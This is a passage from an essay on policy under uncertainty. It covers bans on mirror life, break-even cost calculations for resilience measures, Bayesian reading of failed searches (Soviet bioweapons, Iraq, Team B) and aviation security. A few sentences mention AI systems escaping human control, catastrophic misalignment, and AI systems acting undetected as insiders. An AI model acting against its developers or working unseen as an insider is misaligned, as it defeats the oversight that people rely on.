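The warning has had some effect. Ireland reports that the European Union, the United States and China have all funded work on mirror life, in some cases as late as 2019, but that no research group is now known to be trying to make a mirror organism. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board said that the ability to make one was still growing. Laboratories have already built mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material. Other biologists, for unrelated reasons, are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch,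 and someone could one day combine the two lines of work.

In 2026 the White House issued a policy that bars federal funding for seven kinds of biological research, including mirror life. The Chinese journal 科技导报 (2026) reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* that scientists who break the rules can lose their grants and any new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. No government had outlawed mirror life by September 2026. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some of the scientists who think mirror organisms are possible are campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions, but others disagree about whether it is time for a ban.

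### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids every option, including precaution itself. A government that keeps a drug off the market until its makers prove it safe leaves patients with the disease, and it can't prove that the delay is safe either. Likewise, if nobody could work at the imaginary spy agency until a test had shown that he wasn't a spy, the agency would have to close, and the country would lose whatever protection it provided.

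The American policy illustrates the problem. In 2025 the government suspended 40 projects as possibly dangerous pathogen research, and 科技导报 reports that they remain suspended under the new rules. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will add to the confusion. 科技导报 quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could be too loose as well as too strict.

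Defenders of precaution can reply that the risks of acting and of holding back are seldom equal. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes. Forgoing mirror bacteria would mean giving up some research and perhaps a cheaper way to make certain drugs, though chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, including possible drugs that last longer in the body. Creating mirror bacteria could destroy a large part of life on Earth. I think this reply succeeds for mirror life, but it depends on comparing how large and how likely the losses are, which strong precaution was supposed to make unnecessary. The reply gives much less support to the suspension of tuberculosis research.

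### Who obeys a ban

Another objection is that only honest people obey bans. A careful university laboratory will give up its work on mirror cells, while a bioweapons programme carries on in secret. Iraq, for example, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The American rules have this weakness even as written, because they apply only to federally funded research, and controlling the rest would require an act of Congress. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* finds the same gap in the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. A company that pays for its own research is outside both policies, even if it hides nothing.

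One reply is that rogue laboratories depend on honest scientists' research. A rogue laboratory that wanted to build a mirror bacterium today would have to solve problems that may take the whole field decades. If universities solve them and publish the answers, a much smaller group could build one. Ireland quotes the UN board's warning that continued progress could lower the cost and increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it. A ban that only honest scientists obey would therefore still slow down everyone else. This reply weakens as AI becomes able to do the missing research, because a rogue laboratory would then depend less on honest scientists.

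A ban can also help inspectors, because they then only have to show that an activity is happening. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, an undeclared enrichment plant is a violation whatever its owner says it is for. Where an activity is legal, most signs of it are innocent, so inspectors have to work out what the owner intends. The polygraph is unreliable for the same reason, since most people who fail it have an innocent explanation.

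Forbidding what cannot be inspected works only if the forbidden thing has few lawful uses. A ban on finished mirror organisms would meet that condition, but it would give inspectors little to find before it was too late. A ban on all mirror molecules would give them years of warning, but it would also stop the work on new drugs. A ban could instead begin at the mirror form of the machinery that assembles a cell's parts, which nobody can yet make. But drug researchers would like that machinery too, because it could make mirror proteins more cheaply.

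## The case for protections that work without detection

People can break a ban in secret, and inspectors can look in the wrong place. Some people therefore work on protections that don't depend on detecting the threat, which can still work after bans and inspections have failed. The Noto survey showed how well such protections can work against earthquakes. Deciding how much to spend on them is harder when nobody knows how likely a threat is.

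### Making a loss less likely or smaller

In a 1972 paper on how people guard against losses, the economists Gary Becker and Isaac Ehrlich distinguished self-protection, which means spending money to make a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which means spending money to make a loss smaller.

Suppose a shop has a 10% chance each year of a burglary that would take $20,000 in cash. The owner can fit a stronger lock, which cuts the chance to 5%, or take half the cash to the bank every evening, which cuts the loss to $10,000. The lock is self-protection and the trip to the bank is self-insurance. Either would halve the expected loss, from $2,000 a year to $1,000, without the owner needing to know which night the burglar will come.

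If each measure costs $500 a year and the burglar gets in, an owner who relied on the lock loses $20,500, which is $500 more than if he had never bought it. An owner who went to the bank loses only $10,500. In 1985 the economists Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed that, for this reason, a more cautious person may want less self-protection than a bolder one. If losing $20,000 would ruin the shop, the owner should go to the bank.

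*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the same distinction to national security. For instance, a country that imports its food could build a bigger navy to make a blockade less likely, or store grain so that a blockade would do less harm.

Neither kind of measure needs a warning, but some forms of self-insurance need somebody to notice the damage afterwards. If a hacker quietly alters a hospital's records for a year and the hospital keeps its backups for only six months, every backup will contain false records. Backups also don't help against a spy who copies files without changing them.

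### When a protection is worth its cost

A measure is worth adopting if

p × r × L > c

where p is the probability of the harm in a given year, r is the share of the expected loss that the measure removes, L is the loss and c is the yearly cost. The same r covers self-protection and self-insurance, since halving the chance of a loss and halving its size both remove half of the expected loss.

Imagine a country with a 1% chance each year of an attack on its power grid that would do $10 billion of damage. Keeping spare transformers and training staff to run the grid by hand would remove 30% of the expected loss. These measures would be worth 0.01 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $30 million a year, even if nobody could detect an attack in advance.

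The country could instead buy a detector that catches 5% of attacks and lets operators avert 90% of the damage from those it catches. The detector removes 4.5% of the expected loss, so it is worth at most $4.5 million a year, minus the cost of false alarms. It would have to catch a third of attacks to be worth as much as the transformers and training.

Adopting one measure lowers the value of the other. Once the country has its spare transformers and trained staff, an attack does only $7 billion of damage, so the detector is worth $3.15 million a year. A planner who values each measure as if it were the only one will therefore spend too much.

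Sometimes the right amount to spend on protection is zero. A small town next to a missile base might have a 0.1% chance each year of a nuclear strike that would do $5 billion of damage. For $50,000 a year, it could equip basement shelters and teach people to use them. But the blast would destroy nearly every building, so the shelters would prevent perhaps 0.1% of the loss, which makes them worth only $5,000 a year.

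People who favour ignoring such threats would also tell this town to do nothing, but they would have to give the same advice to a town 60 kilometres downwind, which can't see the missile coming or stop it either. The main danger there is radioactive fallout, and staying indoors for a few days could save many lives. If the strike would cost that town $1 billion and the same shelters would remove 10% of the loss, they would be worth $100,000 a year, twice what they cost.

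### When nobody knows the probability

Officials who don't know p can still calculate the break-even probability, c ÷ (r × L), above which a measure is worth its cost. If the transformers and training cost $6 million a year and would save $3 billion in an attack, they pay for themselves when p is above 0.2% a year, or one attack in 500 years. Mueller used the same method to calculate how many deaths the FBI would have to prevent to justify its counterterrorism budget.

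The officials then only need to know whether the true probability is above or below 0.2%. If their experts' estimates run from 0.5% to 5%, they should buy the transformers despite the disagreement. If the estimates run from 0.01% to 1%, they can't decide from this calculation alone.

The table gives the break-even probability for measures that also cost $6 million a year but remove less of the $10 billion loss.

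| Share of the loss removed | Break-even probability per year | The measure pays if attacks come more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | once in 500 years |
| 3% | 2% | once in 50 years |
| 0.3% | 20% | once in 5 years |
| 0.05% | None | It never pays |

A measure that removes 0.05% of the loss saves $5 million per attack, so it would lose money even if an attack were certain every year, and officials can reject it without knowing p.

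An organization can also accept some measures without knowing how likely a threat is, if those measures prevent enough ordinary trouble. Suppose a hospital pays $400,000 a year to keep copies of its records on disconnected disks. If the copies prevent $500,000 a year in losses from broken machines and mistaken deletions, they are worth having even if no hacker ever attacks. If they prevent only $350,000, protection against hackers has to be worth at least the other $50,000. If an attack would cost $100 million and the copies would halve that, a 0.1% yearly chance of attack is enough. Without the ordinary savings, the chance would have to be at least 0.8%.

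*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes a similar argument about scenarios in which people could never regain control of an AI system. It recommends regulating technologies that such a system might turn into weapons, for example by monitoring equipment used to engineer organisms. The same rules would also make catastrophic terrorism less likely. This monitoring is a form of detection, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that an AI model has become dangerous.

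Measures with everyday benefits also ease the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed. A hospital can back up its records because disks break, without waiting for evidence about hackers.

### Designing as if an intruder were already inside

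Many computer-security engineers follow a principle called "assume breach". They design a network as if an intruder were already inside it and ask what he could reach. If a payroll clerk's password opens every system in the company, a thief who steals it can take everything. To prevent this, the engineers divide the network into sections and make users prove who they are at each one, so that a thief with the clerk's password can reach only the payroll system.

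In a large organisation, the assumption that some passwords have been stolen is usually close to the truth. If a company has 10,000 passwords and each has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the company will average about ten thefts a year. The chance of a year without any is less than 1 in 20,000.

"Assume breach" helps engineers decide what to build, but they still need an estimate of p, the probability of a disastrous attack, to decide how much to spend. Treating such an attack as being as certain as a breach would be a mistake, because with p at 100%, the break-even rule would justify spending $3 billion a year on spare transformers and training for the power grid.

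*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives backups, manual controls and paper ballots as examples of resilience against cyberattacks. Other protections leave out a useful feature. Air traffic controllers might want to be able to take over an aircraft remotely when its pilot stops responding, but a hacker could then take it over too. The aircraft that controllers could have saved with this feature count toward c, along with the money.

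### Protection for people who doubt the catastrophe

Someone who doubts that a catastrophe will happen can still favour protections against it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position on AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades as people and organisations learn to use it. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In this scenario, an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developers or users.

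A risk can be called speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on how events unfold, and more observations are unlikely to settle it.

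Narayanan and Kapoor also reject cost-benefit calculations for AI catastrophes. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand, but AI catastrophes have no comparable past cases and no precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong.

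That is a good reason to start with measures that pay for themselves in ordinary times. But the case for other measures still depends on probabilities. A government that spends $50 million a year on something useful only in a catastrophe is acting as if the catastrophe were more likely than the break-even probability, whether or not anyone has calculated that probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor want much of the protection to lie outside the AI models. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user wants it for marketing or phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more trust in email filters and safer browsers, which also work against fraudsters who write their own emails. They expect such defences to help against misaligned AI too. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort similar measures by whether they avoid harmful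 uses of AI, defend against them or repair the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" more broadly than engineers who talk about backups, and include measures that depend on detection. An email filter has to recognise a suspicious message, and their "no regret" policies, which they expect to help however AI develops, include early-warning systems. Part of their programme therefore supports the case for making threats visible.

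Their support for the open release of AI models also fails their own test. They favor it partly so that defenders everywhere can use the models, but they accept that it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so it could do harm if they are wrong about superintelligence. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

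Even though Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, they still want resilience to become central and call it the most neglected defence. The greatest practical advantage of resilience measures may be that people who fear an AI takeover and people who think it a fantasy could both support them, for example by voting to protect a hospital's records.

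### Paying in the quiet years

A protection costs money every year, including years without an attack. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, there is about a 74% chance that thirty years will pass without one. A government that spent $30 million a year on the protection would have spent $900 million by then without ever using it.

The break-even rule already accounts for years without an attack, so those years are no reason to reject a measure that passes it. But they do make the measure easy to cut. If the government stops the training, the staff will gradually forget how to run the grid by hand, and r will fall without anyone noticing until the attack.

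Large one-off costs need to be converted to annual costs before they go into the rule. A $200 million control centre that lasts forty years costs $5 million a year if the government ignores interest, but about $10 million a year at 4% interest. A government that can't afford every measure that passes the rule should begin with those that save the most per dollar.

Governments may also underspend on resilience for political reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that resilience requires legislators to find money and many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly. A president acting alone can restrict AI companies, and the companies bear most of the burden. Kapoor and Narayanan still think resilience would be cheaper than enforcing strict limits on who can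 have powerful AI, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to track.

### Attackers who adapt

A protection prevents less loss once attackers learn to get around it. Ransomware gangs, who scramble a victim's files and demand payment to restore them, often look for backups and destroy them first. A backup on the same network may then be useless, but a copy on a disconnected disk still works.

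In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The same test is useful for other protections. A hidden safe fails it if its only strength is that burglars don't know where it is. A hotel passes it by deleting guests' passport scans at checkout, because a thief can't steal deleted scans, however he gets in.

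An attacker's ability to adapt matters most when he has many routes to choose from. Suppose there are ten equally good routes and the defenders have blocked nine. If the attacker chooses at random, the defenders have removed 90% of the expected loss. If he knows which route is open, he will take it, and the defenders have removed almost none of the loss.

For this kind of reason, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology. The defences would have to work in every relevant field and block every weapon of mass destruction that an AI system or its users might turn to. The paper accepts that defences could still avert some disasters. An attacker who has to use a slower or less deadly method also does less harm, so r rarely falls to zero.

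Defenders can adapt too. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that when malicious programs first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, fixing those flaws faster, and improving browsers and operating systems. Society didn't need to restrict access to computers, but attackers had the advantage for a while and did a lot of damage.

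### Carelessness

People who feel protected may take less care. In a passage quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, Ehrlich and Becker predict that buying insurance will usually discourage self-protection if the insurer can't see what precautions a customer takes. The customer has less to lose from an accident and gets no discount for trying to prevent one.

Insurance can encourage precautions if the insurer checks them and charges careful customers less. The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?* quotes Ehrlich and Yong Yin, who consider this unlikely for typical health insurance because premiums depend on the whole community's costs.

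The same temptation exists with other protections. A company with excellent backups may be slower to repair its software. But carelessness has to be quite severe to cancel the benefit of a good protection. In the power-grid example, the transformers and training cut the expected loss from $100 million a year to $70 million. If the operators then grew careless and the chance of an attack rose from 1% to 1.2%, the expected loss would be $84 million, so the country would still save $16 million a year before costs. The chance would have to reach 1.43% to wipe out the saving. If a measure removed 90% of the loss, the chance of an attack would have to rise tenfold.

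In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws reduced deaths. They found no support for the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

### Losses that nobody can recover from

Self-insurance works by making a loss smaller, as when a hospital restores its records. It is useless when the loss is total. A government can't make a foreign power forget a secret, and if mirror bacteria destroyed most life on Earth, there might be nobody left to recover. Self-protection can still help in these cases by making the loss less likely.

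Partly reducing the chance of an irreversible loss gives only limited protection, because the risk recurs every year. At 1% a year, the chance of the loss happening within a century is 63%. A measure that removes 30% of the yearly risk lowers that to about 50%. The same measure would prevent almost a third of the harm from repairable damage, but it mainly delays a permanent loss, and how useful the delay is depends on whether somebody uses it to end the threat.

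## What the absence of signs shows

Whether a failed search for a hidden threat is reassuring depends on how likely the search was to find the threat if it existed. People who would ignore such threats often point out that nobody has found one, and those who fear them reply that a well-hidden one would leave nothing to find.

### What a failed search is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret weapons programme. Of 1,000 countries like this, 100 would have one. A search method that finds 20% of such programmes would expose 20 and miss 80. It would also find nothing in the 900 countries without a programme. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance of a programme from 10% to 80 in 980, or about 8.2%. A method that finds 90% of programmes would miss only 10, so finding nothing would lower the chance to 10 in 910, or about 1.1%.

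These figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After a search finds nothing, the chance that a programme exists is

p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the chance before the search, q is the chance that the search flags a programme that exists, and f is the chance of a false alarm where there is none. The table assumes no false alarms.

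| Share of programmes that the search finds | Chance after finding nothing, starting from 10% | Chance after finding nothing, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 44% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Two analysts who initially put the probability of a programme at 10% and 50% will still disagree if a weak search finds nothing, but both will think a programme unlikely if a very good search finds nothing. The polygraph with a lenient threshold was an example of a weak search.

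*The Bayes Who Wasn't There*, a blog post, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that absence of evidence is always evidence of absence.

The claim in *The Bayes Who Wasn't There* is correct whenever a search is more likely to raise an alarm when there is a threat than when there isn't, but finding nothing may be only very weak evidence of safety. Martin and Mercer are also right to warn organisations against taking comfort from such a result, because few search hard for insiders.

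When nobody can detect a threat at all, any estimate of its likelihood has to come from something other than the lack of sightings, such as who has the motive and the means.

The rule also applies only if somebody has searched. People often say there is no good reason to think something is dangerous without ever having looked into it. The philosophers Eva and Hartmann give the example of leaving a fan on overnight, and note that Bayesian theory has no standard way to update on a mere lack of evidence.

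Finding nothing can be evidence of a threat, but only if finding nothing is more likely when the threat is real than when it isn't. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and he was right. The missing papers were evidence of a bomb project because physicists with nothing to hide would probably have kept publishing.

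### Programmes that searches missed

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons. At about the same time, its leaders began a new programme to make germs deadlier through genetic engineering. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated in the world.

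Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the Soviet bioweapons programme. The civilian sites operated under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug enterprise. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for bombs, and the Biological Weapons Convention required no routine inspections. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions, so a single defector could reveal only part of the programme.

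There were some signs, such as an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. In the 1990s researchers found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A leak would produce that pattern, whereas infected meat would probably have made people ill in other parts of the city too.

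According to the University of Maryland (2013), the first major defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes and left in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the treaty. Nobody had used the weapons in war, but for almost two decades Western governments had planned their defences around a small fraction of the real threat.

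American intelligence agencies made a plainer mistake in November 1990, when they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, defectors and other sources revealed that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a later American inquiry, quotes an assessment that Iraq had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

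International inspectors had kept to Iraq's declared sites. Such a search could catch 90% of violations at those sites and still have no chance of finding work done elsewhere, so analysts need to estimate q for the particular programme they fear. The agencies were lucky that their mistake was exposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war, before it could finish a bomb.

### Weapons that did not exist

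The surprise of 1991 helped to cause the opposite error. In October 2002 the American agencies reported that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its investigators found no biological or chemical stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. A commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments, according to the Arms Control Association.

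The WMD Commission thought it was reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden programmes before and had obstructed inspectors. Only a handful of his advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop work and destroy stocks. But the commission criticised analysts because their suspicion became so strong that they wanted proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some of them took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment.

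Iraq had been buying strong aluminium tubes, and most US intelligence agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, which analysts called a cover story. But Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement was almost worthless as evidence either way.

The tubes themselves were much better evidence. They had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Suppose an analyst first thinks the tubes are equally likely to be for rockets or centrifuges, and puts the chance of such a match at 90% if they are for rockets and 10% if they are for centrifuges. After seeing the match, he should put the chance that they are for centrifuges at 10%. The analysts in effect ignored this evidence by asking only whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge.

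United Nations inspectors had also returned to Iraq in November 2002. They carried out hundreds of inspections, including at undeclared sites, and found no stockpiles. They could have missed something, but their search was much better than the one that failed before 1991, so officials should have become less confident that the weapons existed.

The agencies had reasoned better in 1997, when a joint assessment reported no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme but added that analysts could not be certain it hadn't. This was less useful to a president who wanted a clear answer, but it was an honest description of what a weak search had shown.

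Nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, and said the analysts all denied it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objects that the commission's report describes two CIA analysts who lost their posts for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. If doubters lose their jobs, a lack of complaints from those who remain is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

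The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. The intelligence was the main public argument for invading, though not the only cause of the war.

### The submarine detector that nobody had seen

In 1976 George Bush, then head of the CIA, let a panel of outside experts known as Team B write a rival to the official estimate of Soviet military strength. According to the official estimate, the Soviet Union had little chance of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. These submarines mattered because they could survive a surprise attack and strike back.

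Team B knew that the Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to find submarines without listening for them, such as by detecting their magnetism or wakes. In its declassified report, the panel said it was "difficult to understand" why no such system was in service, and suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed some.

Team B was right to take a hidden system seriously, but the lack of sightings should have made it less worried overall. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the research had failed, a 20% chance that it had produced a system the Americans would notice, and a 20% chance that it had produced one they wouldn't. Seeing nothing rules out the noticeable system. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hidden system then rises from 20% to 25%, which is why the reasoning is tempting, but the chance of any working system falls from 40% to 25%.

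Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, writes in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the threat Team B feared never arose. But a more modest version of its guess was correct. Soviet attack submarines did carry a device for detecting wakes, according to GeoGarage (2017). A 1974 American intelligence report had judged such methods unlikely to work at long range, which hunting missile submarines across an ocean would require.

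The panel made a better argument when it objected that the official forecast was too close to zero. American experts understood little of the Soviet research, so they had no basis for ruling out success. Such ignorance is a reason to stay near the original estimate, but Team B used it to argue for a higher one.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) defends the Team B panel for exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Official estimates had made this mistake. In 1964 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, on the assumption that it wanted only enough to deter an attack, but the actual number was 1,371. According to the CIA retrospective, such underestimates led to greater alarm in the 1970s, much as the surprise in Iraq did later. Team B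 then erred in the other direction, predicting that the Soviet Union would have about 500 of a new bomber by early 1984, when it actually had 235.

It is less clear what harm Team B's errors did. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks whether the panel contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s. Garthoff finds that the panel had little direct effect on later official estimates, though somebody leaked its conclusions to the press and it encouraged the military agencies that already agreed with it.

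### The programmes nobody has found

Historians can study only the hidden programmes that eventually came to light. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, and Iraq's was revealed after it lost a war. A small programme with loyal staff, in a country that never loses a war, might not appear in any history. The known cases therefore probably make secrets look harder to keep than they are. The same is true of spies, some of whom go undiscovered for years. Martin and Mercer are not surprised that few cases of AI systems acting as insiders are known, since nobody is actively looking for them.

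Russia's military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders in 2016, when Zilinskas discussed whether the government might begin a new weapons programme. A lack of reports from inside them would show very little about whether one had begun.

False suspicions can also go undiscovered. Americans learned they were wrong about Iraq because their army occupied and searched the country, but few suspicions get such a thorough test. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the army destroyed its stocks in front of reporters. In August 1972 four Soviet officials visited former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. Visiting a few buildings couldn't show what was happening in the rest of the country, but the programme really had ended. Zilinskas thinks distrust was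 an important influence on the Soviet decision to build a bigger one.

Investigators can sometimes estimate how many cases they have all missed. Suppose two agencies search independently for secret laboratories. One finds 10, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second agency found 40% of the first agency's laboratories, so the 8 it found are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together the agencies have found 14, leaving about 6 undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if some laboratories are hidden so well that neither agency could find them.

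### Testing the search

People who disagree about what a failed search shows often disagree about q, the chance that the search would find a laboratory if one existed. They can try to measure it. A government could have one team hide 50 mock laboratories and another team look for them. If the searchers found 10, q would be about 20%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Anywhere in that range, finding nothing would lower a 10% suspicion only to between 7% and 9%, so nobody could reasonably treat the failed search as proof that there is no laboratory.

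Showing that a search is excellent takes many more trials. If something has not happened in N independent trials, its true rate is probably below about 3 in N, which statisticians call the "rule of three" (Cook, 2011). If searchers found all 300 planted laboratories, they could be fairly confident that they miss no more than 1% of similar laboratories.

Real opponents may hide things better than the team that plants the test targets. That team should therefore know how the searchers work and have a reason to beat them. The test targets should also match the size of the real ones, especially in a search for secret data centres.

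Analysts can also test their methods on old cases. They could study records from Soviet institutes that made weapons and from others that made only vaccines, without knowing which were which. This would measure false alarms as well as misses. But the test could include only weapons institutes that were eventually exposed, so the methods may do worse against those that remain hidden.

Some disputes can be settled by a prediction made in advance, without an experiment. Before Iraq explained what its aluminium tubes were for, an analyst could have predicted that it would say rockets, whether they were for rockets or centrifuges. Iraq's explanation therefore couldn't help show which was true.

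## Evidence from counterterrorism

A government can test a search by hiding items for searchers to find. Testing whether a protection would stop a terrorist is harder, because few terrorists try to get past it. Aviation has some of the best evidence, since governments have spent heavily on protecting planes from hijackers without knowing who the hijackers will be or when they will strike.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

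After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration made airlines fit stronger cockpit doors to more than 6,000 planes. The government also expanded its force of air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers, from 33 to several thousand. Neither measure depends on advance warning of an attack, but a marshal helps only if he is on the targeted flight, whereas every plane has a stronger door.

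Stewart and Mueller, who objected to the FBI following up every lead, also studied aviation security. Their 2008 paper, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, divides the yearly cost of each measure by the number of lives it would save. It assumes that without any new security, hijackers would repeat 11 September every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year.

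Stewart and Mueller then estimated how much of this risk each measure removes. They assumed that checks before boarding, such as intelligence and screening, would stop half of the attacks. They split the other half equally between cockpit doors, air marshals and passengers who fight back, so each would stop a sixth of the attacks. But according to press reports, marshals are on 5% of flights or fewer. Stewart and Mueller used 10%, because marshals favour riskier flights, and so cut the marshals' share to a tenth of a sixth, or about 1.7%.

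| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 16.7% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

American regulators usually accepted between $1 million and $10 million per life.

The shares of risk are judgements. Stewart and Mueller suspect that passengers deserve a share larger than a sixth, since they have foiled more hijackings than doors or marshals have, and they cost nothing. But the comparison holds even if the shares are far off. Doors would still cost less than $10 million per life saved if they removed only 1.4% of the risk, while marshals would have to remove 30% to meet the same threshold, which they can't do while flying on 10% of planes.

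The guess about how often hijackers would strike matters more. If they would carry out an attack like 11 September only once in 125 years, the doors would cost $10 million per life saved, at the top of the accepted range.

### What the later analyses changed

In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) counted economic damage as well as deaths, and assumed a loss of $50 billion from one airliner flown into a major building. They also stopped guessing how often hijackers would strike and used the break-even rule instead.

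This time they estimated the effect of security layer by layer. They assumed that each of 11 checks before boarding had a 10% chance of stopping a hijacker, so the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%. Passengers, crew, any police officers on board and the cockpit door raised the chance of stopping a hijacker to 93%. They then asked how much one more measure would add.

One candidate was a secondary barrier, a light gate that the crew close across the aisle before opening the cockpit door. Pilots have to open the door for meals and toilet breaks, and a trained team could rush through it in seconds.

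| Measure added | Yearly cost | Extra risk removed | It pays if, without security, hijackers would succeed more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | once in 200 years |
| Pilots with guns | $22 million | 2% | once in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 times a year |

The figure for marshals is generous because Stewart and Mueller rounded their best estimate up from 0.6% to 1%. At 0.6%, marshals would be cost-effective only if there were four such attacks a year.

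They also estimated the cost of a package with secondary barriers, a quarter of the marshals and double the budget for armed pilots. Keeping the other three-quarters of the marshals would cost $900 million a year and remove another 0.1% of the risk. That would be worth the cost only if there were at least 18 attacks a year.

The calculation assumes that the layers work independently, like the company's five scans for hackers, but they may not. For example, a passenger who thinks there is a marshal on board may wait for him to act. Stewart and Mueller call their estimates uncertain and subjective, but they found that halving or doubling the main ones did not change the ranking.

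*Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) examines the threat of a passenger with a bomb, which a cockpit door cannot stop. Stewart and Mueller converted verbal judgements into numbers, treating "probably not" as a 25% chance of stopping the bomber and "almost certainly not" as 5%. They found that air marshals return about two cents for each dollar spent against bombs.

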